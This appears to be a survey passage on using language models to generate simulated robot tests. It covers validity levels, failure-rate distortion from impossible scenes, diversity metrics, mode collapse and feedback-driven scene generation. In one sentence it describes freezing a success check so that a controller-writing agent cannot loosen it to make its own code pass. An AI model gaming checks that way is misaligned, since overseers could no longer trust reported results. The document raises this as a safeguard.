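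Instructions written by ordinary users would be a better guide to everyday failures. Srikanth and colleagues collected some by asking each participant to write one natural instruction and one meant to confuse the robot, but they didn't publish success rates for either kind.

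## Does the generated code run, and can the task be done?

A failed rollout is evidence about a policy only if the test was sound. That is hard to guarantee when a language model writes the tests, because it can write hundreds in the time a person needs to check a few. Generator developers say software can do most of the checking.

### Five levels of validity

A test can be valid at five levels, which get harder to check further down the table.

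| Level | What has to hold | How the bowl test could fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Parses | The code follows the rules of the programming language | A bracket is missing |
| Loads | The simulator builds the scene without an error | The code asks for a bowl that isn't in the object library |
| Rests | Objects stay put, without overlap or collapse | The bowl starts inside the plate and shoots off when the physics begins |
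| Solvable | The robot can physically complete the task | The plate is beyond the arm's reach |
| Scored correctly | The success predicate matches the instruction | The instruction mentions the plate, but the predicate checks a tray |

A computer can check the first two levels by running the code, and the third by simulating the scene under gravity for a few seconds. Whoever checks the last two has to know what the robot can do and what the instruction means. A pass rate is therefore hard to interpret if readers don't know which level it refers to.

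### How impossible scenes distort a failure count

Suppose a generator writes 200 scenes, and 30 of them are impossible. The policy fails all 30, plus 34 of the other 170. The tester sees 64 failures, but 30 of them (47%) come from impossible scenes. The measured failure rate is 32%, although the policy fails only 20% of the possible scenes.

Only 15% of the scenes were bad. They make up almost half the failures because the policy fails every one of them. If a share q of the scenes is impossible and the policy fails a share f of the rest, the false share of all failures is:

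q ÷ (q + (1 − q) × f)

The problem gets worse as policies improve. The table keeps the same 200 scenes and changes only the policy.

| Failure rate on possible scenes | Real failures | False failures | False share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 85 | 30 | 26% |
| 20% | 34 | 30 | 47% |
| 10% | 17 | 30 | 64% |

A generator good enough to test a weak policy may therefore be nearly useless for a strong one. Impossible scenes do less harm when a tester compares two policies on the same scenes, because both policies fail all 30 impossible ones and the gap between their failure counts doesn't change.

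### GenSim's mistakes in 2023

In GenSim, Wang and colleagues measured how often generated code passed three successive checks: whether its syntax was correct, whether it ran, and whether a scripted robot could then complete the task. They also kept an "error book" of GPT-4's typical mistakes and added it to later prompts. Some mistakes stopped the code from running, such as naming object files that didn't exist or asking for the third item in a pair. Others produced a bad task, such as one with blocks too large to stack. One task told the robot to lift a ball over a wall of boxes with a spatula, which the available movements didn't properly support.

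Three people checked 30 tasks generated by GenSim, mostly by watching a video of each for about ten seconds. One person passed 80% of the tasks, another 63% and the third 41%. The wide spread suggests they had different standards, so none of these figures is a reliable estimate of GenSim's quality.

The hardest faults to catch were mismatches between the instruction and the code. In one of GenSim's published examples, the instruction is to build a pyramid in each of four zones, with the colours red, blue, green and yellow "from bottom to top". But the code sets the red, blue and green targets side by side at the same height and puts only yellow above them. A robot that stacked the colours in the stated order would fail, while the scripted robot passes because it reads its targets from the same code. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their pass rates don't capture this kind of error.

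### Code that runs without producing a working robot

*LLMs as MDP Designers* (Je-Gal, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares how often generated code runs with how often it works. The researchers asked several systems to turn a written task into a complete training environment in the simulator Isaac Lab, including what the policy observes, what earns reward and when an attempt ends. The five tasks were balancing a pole on a cart, walking with a four-legged robot, walking with a humanoid, reaching a target with an arm, and lifting an object. Each system tried each task ten times. The researchers then trained a policy in every environment that ran, and counted the environment as working if the policy passed at least 16 of 20 test episodes.

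The table shows results averaged over the five tasks. Codex and Claude Code are coding agents, running GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 respectively. ARPG is the researchers' own system, also built on GPT-5.2.

| System | Environment ran | Trained policy worked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3, one attempt | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2, with error messages | 62% | 22% |
| Codex | 56% | 26% |
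| Claude Code | 94% | 26% |
| ARPG | 88% | 72% |

The pole task inflates some of these averages. Without it, Claude Code's environments ran in 37 of 40 trials but produced a working policy in only three.

The faulty environments often contained rules that conflicted with the task. In one humanoid environment, Codex wrote a rule that ended the attempt whenever any part of the robot except its feet touched something with more than 10 newtons of force, so the robot had little chance to recover from a stumble. In some lifting environments, Claude Code wrote a reward function that gave no reward for raising the object until the gripper had met a strict definition of a grasp.

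ARPG avoids many of these clashes by writing the design in a fixed order. It starts with the task's parameters and objective, then adds the variables and constraints, and finally defines the reward. When an agent has low confidence in its own step, another agent checks that step against a list. Je-Gal and colleagues also tried a version that wrote all the parts at once. For reaching and lifting, its code still ran in 19 of 20 trials, but none produced a working policy.

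These figures are probably too pessimistic for stress testing. A test of an existing policy doesn't need a reward, so a badly designed one does no harm, although a bad rule for ending an attempt still does. Some of the lifting environments ended the attempt if the object's height fell below 0.25 or 0.32 metres, without specifying where the table was. If the table top is at height zero, that rule ends every attempt before the robot moves. The models are also several releases behind the best current ones. With only ten trials per task, a system that never succeeds could still have a true success rate of up to 28%.

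### Stable rooms with doors that don't open

Many generators check that objects stay still. In *ScIntBench*, Ying, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the objects could also be used. They gave 12 scene generators the same 30 room descriptions and tried 203 actions in the resulting rooms, such as pushing a chair or opening a fridge. Seven generators produced scenes that supported none of the actions. The table shows the other five.

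| System | Stability at rest | Actions that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 98.3% | 11.5% |
| Codex | 97.5% | 27.8% |
| Claude Code | 94.8% | 36.9% |
| SceneSmith | 77.0% | 27.4% |
| Holodeck | 51.4% | 17.4% |

SAGE had the most stable scenes and the lowest success rate of the five. In one of its rooms, the fridge looked right but had no hinge. Codex and SceneSmith each made a fridge whose door moved by less than half a degree, when the test required 60 degrees. SceneSmith reports 96% stability in its own physics test but scored well below that in this comparison, so stability scores depend on who sets up the test.

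Across the 12 systems, 1,534 of the 2,436 attempted combinations of scene and action couldn't start because an object or a physical property such as a joint was missing. The seven systems that supported no actions would account for 1,421 of these, so most failures in the other five probably came during the action.

The actions were reasonable, since all ten of the tasks that Ying and colleagues repeated in established interactive scenes succeeded. At most five succeeded in any generator's scenes. These results apply mainly to furnished rooms. A tabletop generator would probably do better, because a test with rigid bowls and plates needs no hinges.

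### Repairing the code

The simplest repair is to send the error message back to the model and ask for a correction. Between the two GPT-5.2 rows in the Je-Gal results, the share of environments that ran rose from 0% to 62% with up to five rounds of revision. On the pole task, the model went from complete failure to complete success. On the other four tasks, its code ran much more often, but the underlying design was no more likely to be right, because a fault that doesn't crash the program produces no error message.

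*PhysCodeBench* (2026) has the same limitation. In each of its 1,200 problems, a model writes a physics simulation, and expert-written checks test the simulator's state. A group of cooperating agents raised the share of checks passed from 23.8% to 70.6%, but the agent that corrects errors acts only when the code fails to run, so it doesn't correct programs that run but simulate the wrong thing.

Repairs can also introduce new errors. Je-Gal and colleagues examined 60 repairs that ARPG made to its humanoid designs, using seven checklist items for each. The number of satisfied items rose from 216 to 316 out of 420, but 30 of the original 216 were no longer satisfied after the repairs. A generator should therefore rerun every check after each repair, including those the design had already passed.

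#### Settling and collision checks

Several generators already check the third level. RoboLab's settling test finds objects that slide or fall under gravity, RoboGen pushes overlapping objects apart, and Q-DEG repairs invalid layouts.

For objects with doors or drawers, the check must also cover movement. Li and colleagues' survey gives a collision rate of 45.5% for one system, Articraft, when a single joint moves. A newer system using the same language model cut this to 1.7%.

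#### Starting from the finished task

*RoboPlayground* (Wang, Ung et al., 2026) extended the settling test to the success predicate. The system turns a person's description of a block-building task into code. It then builds the scene with the task already completed, lets the blocks settle, and checks that the predicate is true and stays true. If the task is to build a tower and the finished tower falls over, the system changes the positions or relaxes the geometry, then runs the checks again.

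With all validation switched off, most of the code still compiled, but only 12% of tasks met their own success predicate. Checks on the text of the code alone raised this to 96.2%, and the full set of checks raised it to 100%. This gives some support to the view that software can do most of the checking, although the study covered only 26 tasks in a simple world of blocks.

Even if the finished tower is stable, the arm may not be able to build it. The blocks might start out of reach, or the gripper might not fit between them. The same test should run on the starting scene, where the predicate has to be false, because otherwise a policy could pass without moving.

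### What a motion planner can prove

A task and motion planner can show that a task is solvable by completing it in simulation. It chooses an order of grasps and placements, then searches for arm movements that don't hit anything. RoboPlayground used the planner cuTAMP to produce successful demonstrations for the tasks on which it trained policies.

A planner's failure doesn't prove that a task is impossible. Many planners try random movements until they find a path or run out of time, so they can't establish that no path exists. A planner may also lack a movement that the task needs. One that can only grasp from above will fail on a bowl under a low shelf, even though another policy might slide the bowl out. A planner's safety margins may also rule out a gap that the arm could just fit through. The task therefore can't be counted as impossible in the rooms where SceneSmith's planner failed.

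Discarding every scene that the planner can't solve also biases the test. Take the 200 scenes again, and suppose the planner solves 150 of the 170 possible ones. Dropping the other 50 removes all 30 impossible scenes, but also 20 possible ones, which are likely to be hard. If the policy fails 14 of those 20, only 20 real failures remain in the 150 scenes. The test then understates the policy's failure rate, measuring 13% instead of 20%.

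It would be better to sort the scenes into three groups. Those where the planner succeeded are solvable. Simple geometry can prove some of the others impossible, for example when the plate is beyond the arm's full reach. The rest are undecided, and only those that the policy failed need another check, such as a person steering the simulated arm.

### Checking the score

A planner can't catch a wrong predicate if it gets its goal from the same code. If a model misreads "behind the plate" as "beside the plate", the planner will put the bowl beside the plate and the predicate will accept the result.

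One remedy is to have different agents write the success check and the controller. PyRUA-DataFarm, a system described by Li and colleagues, freezes the check before the second agent writes the controller, so that agent can't loosen the check to make its own controller pass. But if the first agent misunderstood the task, the mistake stays in the frozen check.

It is also hard to measure how often the predicate and the instruction agree. With every check switched on in RoboPlayground, human reviewers accepted all the tasks, but a language model rated the match between instruction and success code at 73.6 out of 100. Either the reviewers missed some mismatches or the model was too strict, and it's impossible to tell which from these two figures.

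Instead of using a predicate, a tester could ask a model to watch the rollout and judge whether it succeeded. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on this task with recordings of 2,197 robot attempts. The best model averaged 77%, where guessing scores 50%. When the evidence was unclear, the models tended to answer "success", which would hide real failures in a stress test. Newer models may do better, and the accuracy of SceneSmith's evaluator suggests that access to the simulator's state should help.

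### Hand-made tests have these faults too

People make the same mistakes, so none of this counts against language models in particular. *Faster and Better?* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports 22 bugs and four design weaknesses in seven established benchmarks. The table shows five of these faults.

| Level | Benchmark | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Rests | LIBERO-PRO | After a change of room, objects start in midair, fall and bounce off the table |
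| Solvable | RoboDojo | The robot has to put the remaining objects in a drawer, but there are none |
| Scored correctly | RoboCasa | The starting counter and the destination can be the same, so the task is complete before the robot moves |
| Scored correctly | RoboTwin | The predicate requires a shoe to point one way, but the instruction doesn't mention this |
| Scored correctly | RoboTwin | The robot has to pick up a bottle and drop it in a bin, but knocking it off the table can also count |

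Another LIBERO-PRO bug affects how to read the instruction-following results. The benchmark gave the policy the instruction "turn on the stove" while the predicate required the stove to be off, because the program took the wording from an old file name. After the researchers fixed the bugs, π0.5's success rate on the changed tasks rose from 0.4% to 53.2% in the Spatial suite and from 0% to 10.6% in the Object suite.

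Policies may therefore have scored near zero on some of LIBERO-PRO's changed tasks because they obeyed the instruction they received. Fang and colleagues wrote their own new instructions and still saw policies repeat the old task, so the weakness is real, but LIBERO-PRO probably exaggerates it.

Physical properties can also be wrong. RoboTwin's hammer had a mass of one gram, and when Chen and colleagues gave it a realistic mass, π0.5's success rate at hitting a block fell from 79% to 27%. A settling test would not have caught this error, because a one-gram hammer also lies still on a table.

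Hand-made benchmarks do have one advantage: many laboratories run the same tasks, so someone eventually notices an odd result, and one correction helps everybody. A tester who generates a new suite for each policy has no other laboratories to catch errors in the tasks.

Chen and colleagues' method would still work on generated suites. They were comparing π0.5 with faster versions that approximate its calculations, and became suspicious when one scored higher than the original. They then plotted each object's path against the region that the predicate accepts, and watched videos only where the plot looked wrong. Recording every rollout would have made the tests take about 85% longer.

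## Are generated tests varied, or do they cluster around familiar situations?

Valid tests are of little use if they are all alike, because a hundred scenes with the bowl in slightly different places may all reveal the same weakness. Critics of language-model generators expect such repetition because the models learned from what people tend to write about. This is hard to check because the usual measures of variety often give conflicting results.

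### Comparing descriptions, pictures and movements

Most studies compare the written descriptions of the tasks. BLEU scores a text by how many of its short word sequences also appear in a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU scores each description in a suite against all the others and averages the results, so a high value means a lot of repeated phrasing.

Two descriptions can also mean the same thing in different words. To catch this, researchers use embeddings, lists of numbers that a neural network assigns to texts so that similar meanings get similar lists. The usual comparison between two lists a and b is their cosine similarity:

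(a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

The cosine similarity between two texts is 1 when the lists of numbers representing them point in the same direction, and close to 0 when the texts have little in common. Some papers report the average similarity and others report one minus the average, so a high number can mean either little variety or a lot.

Image distance applies the same idea to pictures. A program renders the start of each scene, an image network turns the picture into numbers, and the tester compares the numbers. Trajectory coverage measures the robot's motion. A simple version divides the space above the table into small cubes and calculates the share that the gripper passes through. Successful demonstrations are best for this, because a policy that moves its arm aimlessly would also score well.

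The table shows whether each measure would register some changes to the bowl task.

| Change | Text | Image | Trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same task in new words | Yes | No | No |
| White table instead of brown | Only if the description mentions it | Yes | No |
| Bowl starts 20 cm further left | Only if the description mentions it | Slightly | Yes |
| Heavier bowl that looks the same | Only if the description mentions it | No | Hardly |

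### Counting situations and pairs of factors

Diversity measures only how different the tests are from one another. Measuring coverage requires first defining the space that the tests should cover.

If a tester sorts the scenes into categories, Shannon entropy shows how evenly the tests are spread:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of tests in each category. Ten equally common situations give log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. If one situation takes half the tests and the other nine split the rest equally, the result is:

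H = 0.5 × log₂ 2 + 0.5 × log₂ 18 ≈ 2.58 bits

Raising 2 to the power of H gives the effective number of situations. This falls from ten to six, so the lopsided suite is about as varied as one with six equally common situations. The number depends on how situations are categorized, since "fruit in a bowl" could count as one situation or a dozen.

Each factor can also have maximum entropy while important combinations are missing. A suite might use white tables half the time and dim light half the time but never combine them. Measuring coverage of factor pairs reveals such gaps. Suppose five factors, such as table colour, lighting, camera position, bowl position and number of extra objects, have four values each. There are ten ways to choose two factors and 16 combinations of values for each choice, which makes 160 value pairs. One scene sets all five factors, so it covers ten of these pairs.

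If scenes vary in five factors with four values each, a suite needs at least 16 scenes to cover every pair of values from different factors, and a well-chosen set of 16 does so. Testing every full combination would take 4⁵, or 1,024, scenes. Fifty random scenes leave about six pairs untested on average. Suppose instead that the generator favours one value of each factor, using it half the time and splitting the rest evenly among the other three. Fifty scenes then leave about 23 pairs untested on average, nearly all of them combinations of two less favoured values. Clustering therefore does the most harm when a failure requires two unusual conditions at once.

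### Testing the measures on three generators

*On the Evaluation of Generative Robotic Simulations* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compares GenSim, RoboGen and a similar system, BBSEA, on the quality of individual tasks, the diversity of each system's set of tasks, and whether a policy trained on the tasks could handle new versions of them.

Models that can process images judged quality by checking whether the scene fitted the task description and whether the robot finished the task. The completion score used eight frames from a video of the attempt. In one case the robot left a stick on top of a bin instead of inside it, and the attempt scored 2.40 out of 10. On ten tasks, GPT-4V's completion scores agreed reasonably well with human ratings, but those of two other models did not.

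RoboGen's tasks had high completion scores, but many of its scenes were cluttered with colliding objects. GenSim's scenes matched their descriptions best, but its completion scores were low. Chen and colleagues attribute this largely to the vision model being unused to pictures taken from above.

To measure the diversity of the descriptions, they took each task's average similarity to the others and then computed:

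diversity = −average of log(average similarity)

An average similarity of 0.5 gives a score of about 0.69, and less similar tasks score higher. They repeated the calculation with embeddings from four language models. They also collected 40 episodes of robot movement per task and trained a world model, a network that predicts what happens next from the current observation and the robot's action. If the world model predicts badly after training on only ten episodes and improves with more, the movements are probably varied.

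The table shows the results for each group of tasks. In the last column, GenSim's scores include partial credit, with 1 meaning complete success, while the other scores are success rates.

| Group of tasks | Text diversity, MiniLM | Text diversity, Llama 3.1 | World-model error after 10 episodes | Trained policy's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenSim, placement | 0.55 | 0.12 | 245.0 | 0.32 |
| GenSim, assembling | 0.53 | 0.20 | 105.4 | 0.08 |
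| GenSim, stacking | 0.49 | 0.23 | 115.0 | 0.15 |
| GenSim, piles | 0.42 | 0.26 | 68.3 | 0.20 |
| RoboGen, table-top | 0.88 | 0.22 | 16.2 | 0 |
| RoboGen, ground | 0.78 | 0.24 | 45.8 | 0 |
| BBSEA, table-top | 1.22 | 0.24 | 561.6 | 0 |
| BBSEA, drawer | 0.37 | 0.27 | 402.4 | 0 |

MiniLM and Llama 3.1 rank GenSim's four groups in opposite orders. BBSEA's drawer tasks are the least varied group in the table by MiniLM's scores and the most varied by Llama 3.1's. Many of these tasks have almost identical descriptions, such as opening the drawer by its handle, so MiniLM's score is more believable. Across whole collections, three of the four models rank BBSEA first for variety, but Llama 3.2 ranks GenSim first. Chen and colleagues conclude that text measures don't consistently or reliably capture the diversity of generated tasks.

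The world model's errors can be compared more reliably within GenSim than across systems, because each system has its own simulator and way of controlling the robot. In GenSim, the piles group had the lowest error, and all its tasks involve pushing pellets across a table. The placement group, which has different objects and different ways of placing them, had the highest. RoboGen's errors were low mainly because every attempt at a task began from the same state, so they reflect how RoboGen collected its data more than which tasks it invented.

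High diversity scores also didn't go with better training. BBSEA scored highest on most of the diversity measures, yet policies trained on its tasks never succeeded on new versions of them. Chen and colleagues attribute this to repetition within some groups of tasks and variations too large for the policy in others. They studied training data and didn't test whether more varied tasks expose more failures in an existing policy.

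### What the scores for RoboGen and ReGen measure

Wang and colleagues compared 106 RoboGen tasks with tasks from GenSim and from hand-designed benchmarks. The scores below measure similarity, so lower scores mean more varied tasks. ViT and CLIP are image networks.

| Collection | Tasks | Self-BLEU | Text embeddings | Images, ViT | Images, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboGen | 106 | 0.284 | 0.165 | 0.193 | 0.762 |
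| Behavior-100 | 100 | 0.299 | 0.210 | 0.389 | 0.833 |
| RLBench | 106 | 0.317 | 0.200 | 0.375 | 0.864 |
| MetaWorld | 50 | 0.322 | 0.263 | 0.517 | 0.867 |
| ManiSkill2 | 20 | 0.674 | 0.194 | 0.332 | 0.828 |
| GenSim | 70 | 0.378 | 0.288 | 0.717 | 0.932 |

RoboGen was the most varied on all four measures. It had some advantages, since its tasks include walking robots and soft materials, and its objects come from a very large library. GenSim is limited to a small set of objects on one table, so its pictures were bound to look alike. RoboGen also starts many of its prompts with an object chosen at random from a list, so some of its variety comes from random sampling rather than GPT-4.

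Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar comparison for ReGen, which starts from a robot's behaviour and works back to possible causes. They also prompted different models directly for driving scenarios, using a range of sampling settings. Temperature controls how random each word choice is, and top-p limits the choice to the most probable words. Higher scores in this comparison mean more variety.

| Source of driving scenarios | Embedding diversity | Self-BLEU diversity |
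|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt, GPT-3.5 | 0.151 | 0.095 |
| Direct prompt, GPT-4o | 0.168 | 0.608 |
| Direct prompt, temperature and top-p at 0 | 0.149 | 0.414 |
| Direct prompt, temperature and top-p at 1 | 0.177 | 0.781 |
| ChatScene | 0.121 | 0.295 |
| DriveLM, from recorded driving | 0.114 | 0.473 |
| Scenarios based on US crash types | 0.138 | 0.435 |
| ReGen | 0.227 | 0.738 |

More randomness and a newer model both made the wording much more varied but only slightly changed the variety of meaning. ReGen had the highest embedding score with both randomness settings at 0, so its variety must come from its search for causes rather than random word choice. Direct prompting with the settings at 1 had higher Self-BLEU diversity than ReGen, although Nguyen and colleagues say that ReGen beat every alternative on both measures.

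Among the rows based on real events, scenarios drawn from real crash types have lower embedding diversity than GPT-4o's unaided suggestions, but they describe situations in which cars are known to crash. A generator could score higher on diversity without including any of those situations.

ReGen's results for robot arms show another weakness of text-based measures of variety. Its 38 scenes scored 0.656, compared with 0.554 for the ten RoboGen tasks whose reward functions it reused and 0.579 for a larger set of 46 RoboGen tasks. The score rose because the descriptions included a reason for each action, but many of the scenes need the same movement, so they would do little to help a tester find weaknesses in how the arm moves.

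Two studies compared the variety of task descriptions in RoboGen and RLBench, a hand-made benchmark, and got different results. RoboGen's descriptions were more varied in its developers' study, but the two were equally varied in the ReGen study. The ReGen comparison left out RoboGen's walking tasks, which may explain the difference.

### Repeated tasks in robot generators

GenSim provides some of the most direct evidence that language models repeat themselves when they invent robot tasks. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4 could give one task several names, and sometimes several different programs. For example, "color-linked-ball-bowl-ordering" was the same task as "colored-bowl-ball-sorting". They also list three names that all describe putting coloured objects into coloured bowls.

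This happened even though the prompt warned against overlap and gave examples of names that meant the same thing. The team also set the temperature to 1 when asking for ideas, to encourage variety.

GPT-4 favoured task types that were already common in the library, especially when the reflection step was off. It often proposed colour matching and pick-and-place, and less often tasks with ropes or piles. Task types that were common early on could become more common because they could appear as examples in later prompts. However, Wang and colleagues describe the mix of colours, objects and actions across their 120 tasks as balanced, and the small set of objects would have limited the variety of tasks from any generator.

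They also compared the tasks by their code rather than their descriptions, computing an embedding of each program and sorting the programs into six clusters, one mostly about ropes and another mostly about building structures. This should be better at finding duplicates that differ only in name, although it could still miss tasks that have the same goal but different code.

Later systems show similar repetition. RoboLab's model used only a small share of the available success predicates, and SceneSmith's agents arranged furniture too regularly. *VoxScene* (2026) reports that existing generators of indoor scenes often pick the same few 3D models from a much larger library. The numerical optimiser CMA-ES, which doesn't imitate people, also clusters around a few failures when it maximises only the failure rate.

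### Sameness in open-ended text

There is much more evidence about text than about robot scenes. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 language models and collected 50 answers per request from each. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to one request had an average embedding similarity above 0.8. Different models also gave similar answers. Two wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word, though both came from the Qwen family. If this carries over to robot scenes, using several models to write a test suite would add less variety than a tester might hope.

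In the best-known example, most models asked for a metaphor about time answered that time is a river. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the request with 15 newer models and found the river in 80.5% of 750 answers. The rest used many other images, such as a sculptor or a pickpocket. Time was one of the topics with the least varied answers among the 12 they tried.

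Schaeffer and colleagues mainly criticize the reference point Jiang and colleagues gave for their similarity scores, which was the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, between 0.1 and 0.2. Any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, which makes them more similar than that even when their ideas differ. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, the typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some real sameness remains, but much less than the raw scores suggest.

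The same problem affects the scores for robot tasks. Two GenSim descriptions may be similar partly because both tell an arm to move coloured shapes on a table, even if the tasks are different. A fair comparison would need a baseline from tasks that use the same robot and objects but that people agree are different.

Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that nobody had measured how varied people's answers would be. They tried to collect human answers but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. People may well choose the river too. In robotics, there is a hint that human testers overlook the same things, because most of the earlier benchmarks that Fei and colleagues reviewed left out the robot's starting pose.

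### Why models might prefer typical answers

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) attribute part of this clustering to preference training, in which developers adjust a model towards answers that people rate highly. They argue that people like familiar text, so raters favour typical answers even when less typical ones are just as good. They tested this on 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had scored as equally correct. Within these pairs, raters tended to find an answer more helpful if a base model (one without preference training) assigned it a higher probability.

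Their model of the effect is simple. If several answers are equally good, preference training changes their probabilities to:

p(after training) ∝ p(base model)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

Here α is the strength of the raters' preference for typical text, and β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its original behaviour. If raters have any such preference, γ is above 1, so common answers become more likely and rare ones less likely.

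Suppose a base model asked to alter the bowl scene moves the bowl 60% of the time, adds an object 30% of the time, and puts a cloth over the bowl 10% of the time. If γ is 2, squaring these shares and rescaling them to total 100% gives 78%, 20% and 2%. In 20 scenes, a tester would expect two with a cloth before the training, but probably none afterwards.

Preference training can't be the whole explanation. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured the variety of answers after each stage of training Olmo 3, an open seven-billion-parameter model. One version first learned to imitate reasoning written by two other models, and this step removed 62% of the base model's diversity. The preference training that followed removed another 4%. In a version with broader training data, the two steps removed 38% and 23%.

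They also found that, in stories from one version of the model, a measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while a measure of varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Self-BLEU, which measures overlap in wording, could therefore make a test suite from such a model look more varied while its ideas became less varied.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that language models' outputs could be less or more varied than the target data, depending on the model and the dataset. A tester therefore has to measure how varied a generator's outputs are instead of assuming that it will repeat itself.

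*The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) points out that the training text also has gaps. Adjusting later training cannot restore situations that people rarely write down.

### Ways to get less typical tests

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is verbalized sampling, which asks the model for several answers and a probability for each. The prompt can also ask for answers with a probability below 0.10. In creative writing, verbalized sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as an ordinary request, and more capable models benefited more.

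Asking for several answers may matter more than asking for their probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as a plain request for all possible answers, or worse. With GPT-4o, the first 20 answers to simple questions covered 67% of the possibilities with the plain request and 62% or less with verbalized sampling.

When Zhang and colleagues asked a model for US states, its stated probabilities closely matched how often each state appears in a large collection of web text. Probabilities for kitchen scenes that matched web text as closely might still mislead a tester, because they would reflect how often people write about a situation, which may be very different from how often it happens.

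Rewording the request helps in some ways. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to act as a poet with startling imagery, or to work out the most common answer and avoid it. The answers became less similar, and the most common idea made up a smaller share of those they could classify. However, the effective number of ideas rose only from about 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance.

Drawing more samples from the same model adds less and less variety. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) drew up to 200 answers per request from one model, and the growth in variety slowed steadily. Growth slowed less when the model reasoned in a randomly chosen language each time. Sakana AI's *String Seed of Thought* has the model write a random string and use it to make its choice, which also increased variety on a benchmark of novel answers.

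Karouzos and colleagues conclude that prompting and sampling alone can't restore lost variety. Their evidence is narrower than that, because the main change they tried after training was switching off the model's written reasoning. Developers could also address the problem during training. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods that reward novelty or keep good but rare answers.

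All of these results come from text tasks, not robot scenes. *Lost in the Request* (2026) comes closest to testing, using a model to reword requests for email agents. When asked for one rewrite per request, the model kept starting with the same stock phrase, so the tests measured the effect of that phrase rather than the effect of a style. To fix this, the paper asked for six rewrites at once, assigned each a different framing, and kept a valid one whose opening words had appeared least often so far.

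A robot tester could use the same approach. A program could pick a pair of factor values that the suite hasn't covered yet, and the language model could write a sensible scene that includes both. This guarantees coverage of the listed factors while still letting the model add things nobody listed, such as the cloth.

### From "easy to imagine" to "misses important failures"

The case against language-model tests is an argument in four steps:

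1. Language models tend to propose situations that people often write about.
2. Their test suites therefore cluster around familiar situations.
3. The failures that matter happen in unfamiliar situations.
4. The suites therefore miss the failures that matter.

There is good evidence for the first two steps in text, and some in robot scenes. The third step is weaker, because a scene that is familiar to people can still make a policy fail. Moving the camera was the most damaging change in LIBERO-Plus, though a person would hardly notice it. In Karnik and colleagues' tests, a policy failed on the ordinary instruction to pick up the blue cube from the surface. A policy learns only from its training data, which may leave out things that any person has seen thousands of times.

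Failures in familiar situations can also matter more than failures in unusual ones because they happen more often. Suppose a bowl stands beside a plate in 20% of a robot's tasks, and the robot fails 10% of those. That makes 20 failures in every 1,000 tasks. If a cloth covers the bowl in one task out of 1,000 and the robot always fails, that adds only one failure. Each rare failure would have to do about 20 times as much damage as each common one for the two situations to matter equally.

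A better version of the objection is that people don't write about everything that commonly happens. Stories and recipes rarely mention a bowl with its label still on, a drawer left slightly open, or sunlight reflecting off a wet counter. A language model may leave these things out because they are common in kitchens but too dull to describe. That would be more worrying than missing a few bizarre scenes, because a working robot would encounter these everyday details all the time.

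Clustering wastes tests even if the third step is wrong. Once a suite has shown that a policy fails when the bowl moves, another 50 scenes with a moved bowl add little information. They also make the failure count harder to interpret, since one weakness may account for most of the failures.

### Checking against failures from real use

Comparing generated tests with failures recorded on working robots would be the direct way to settle the question. GenSim, RoboGen, ReGen, RoboLab and SceneSmith don't do this. Nguyen and colleagues come closest, because one of the baselines for ReGen follows a US government list of crash types. But they compared only how diverse the two sets of tests were, and didn't check how many of the listed crash types ReGen had produced. ScenicNL turns real crash reports into tests, so it doesn't show whether a model would generate those crashes without the reports.

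For robot arms, a company could hide its failure reports from a language model while the model writes a test suite. People would then count how many of the reported failures match a scene in the suite, and repeat the count for a suite of the same size built from a fixed list of factors. If a suite matched 30 of 50 reports, its coverage would be 60%, give or take about 14 percentage points. The comparison would need clear rules for what counts as a match, since "a bowl in the wrong place" could match almost anything. The reports would also be incomplete, because they cover only places where robots already work and failures that someone recorded.

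## Does feedback from failures lead a language model to harder scenes?

Without rollout results, a language model has no information about whether its scenes exposed many different weaknesses, the same one repeatedly, or none. One remedy is to run the policy, give the model the results and ask for new scenes. Karnik and colleagues did this for the wording of instructions, by adding those that failed to GPT-4o's next prompt. Scenes are harder to revise because a failed rollout can have many causes, and if the model misidentifies the cause, its next batch will change the wrong part of the scene.

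### Steering by training results and success rates

*Eurekaverse* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), an early version of this idea, trained a four-legged robot to do parkour. GPT-4o wrote the obstacle courses as Python code that sets the height of the ground at every point. Eight policies trained in parallel, each on its own courses. The program picked the policy that did best across all the courses so far and gave GPT-4o the courses that policy had trained on, along with statistics such as its success rate. GPT-4o then wrote a variation of each course, and the cycle ran five times.

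After the last round, the policy reached nearly two more goals per course, on average, than one trained on courses designed by people. It also generally did better on a real robot. To check whether the feedback mattered, Liang and colleagues ran a version in which GPT-4o was not given the policy's results and was always asked for harder courses. This version did about as well in the early rounds, but then its policies got worse because the courses no longer matched what they could do. GPT-4o could make courses harder without feedback, but the feedback kept them from becoming too hard to learn from.

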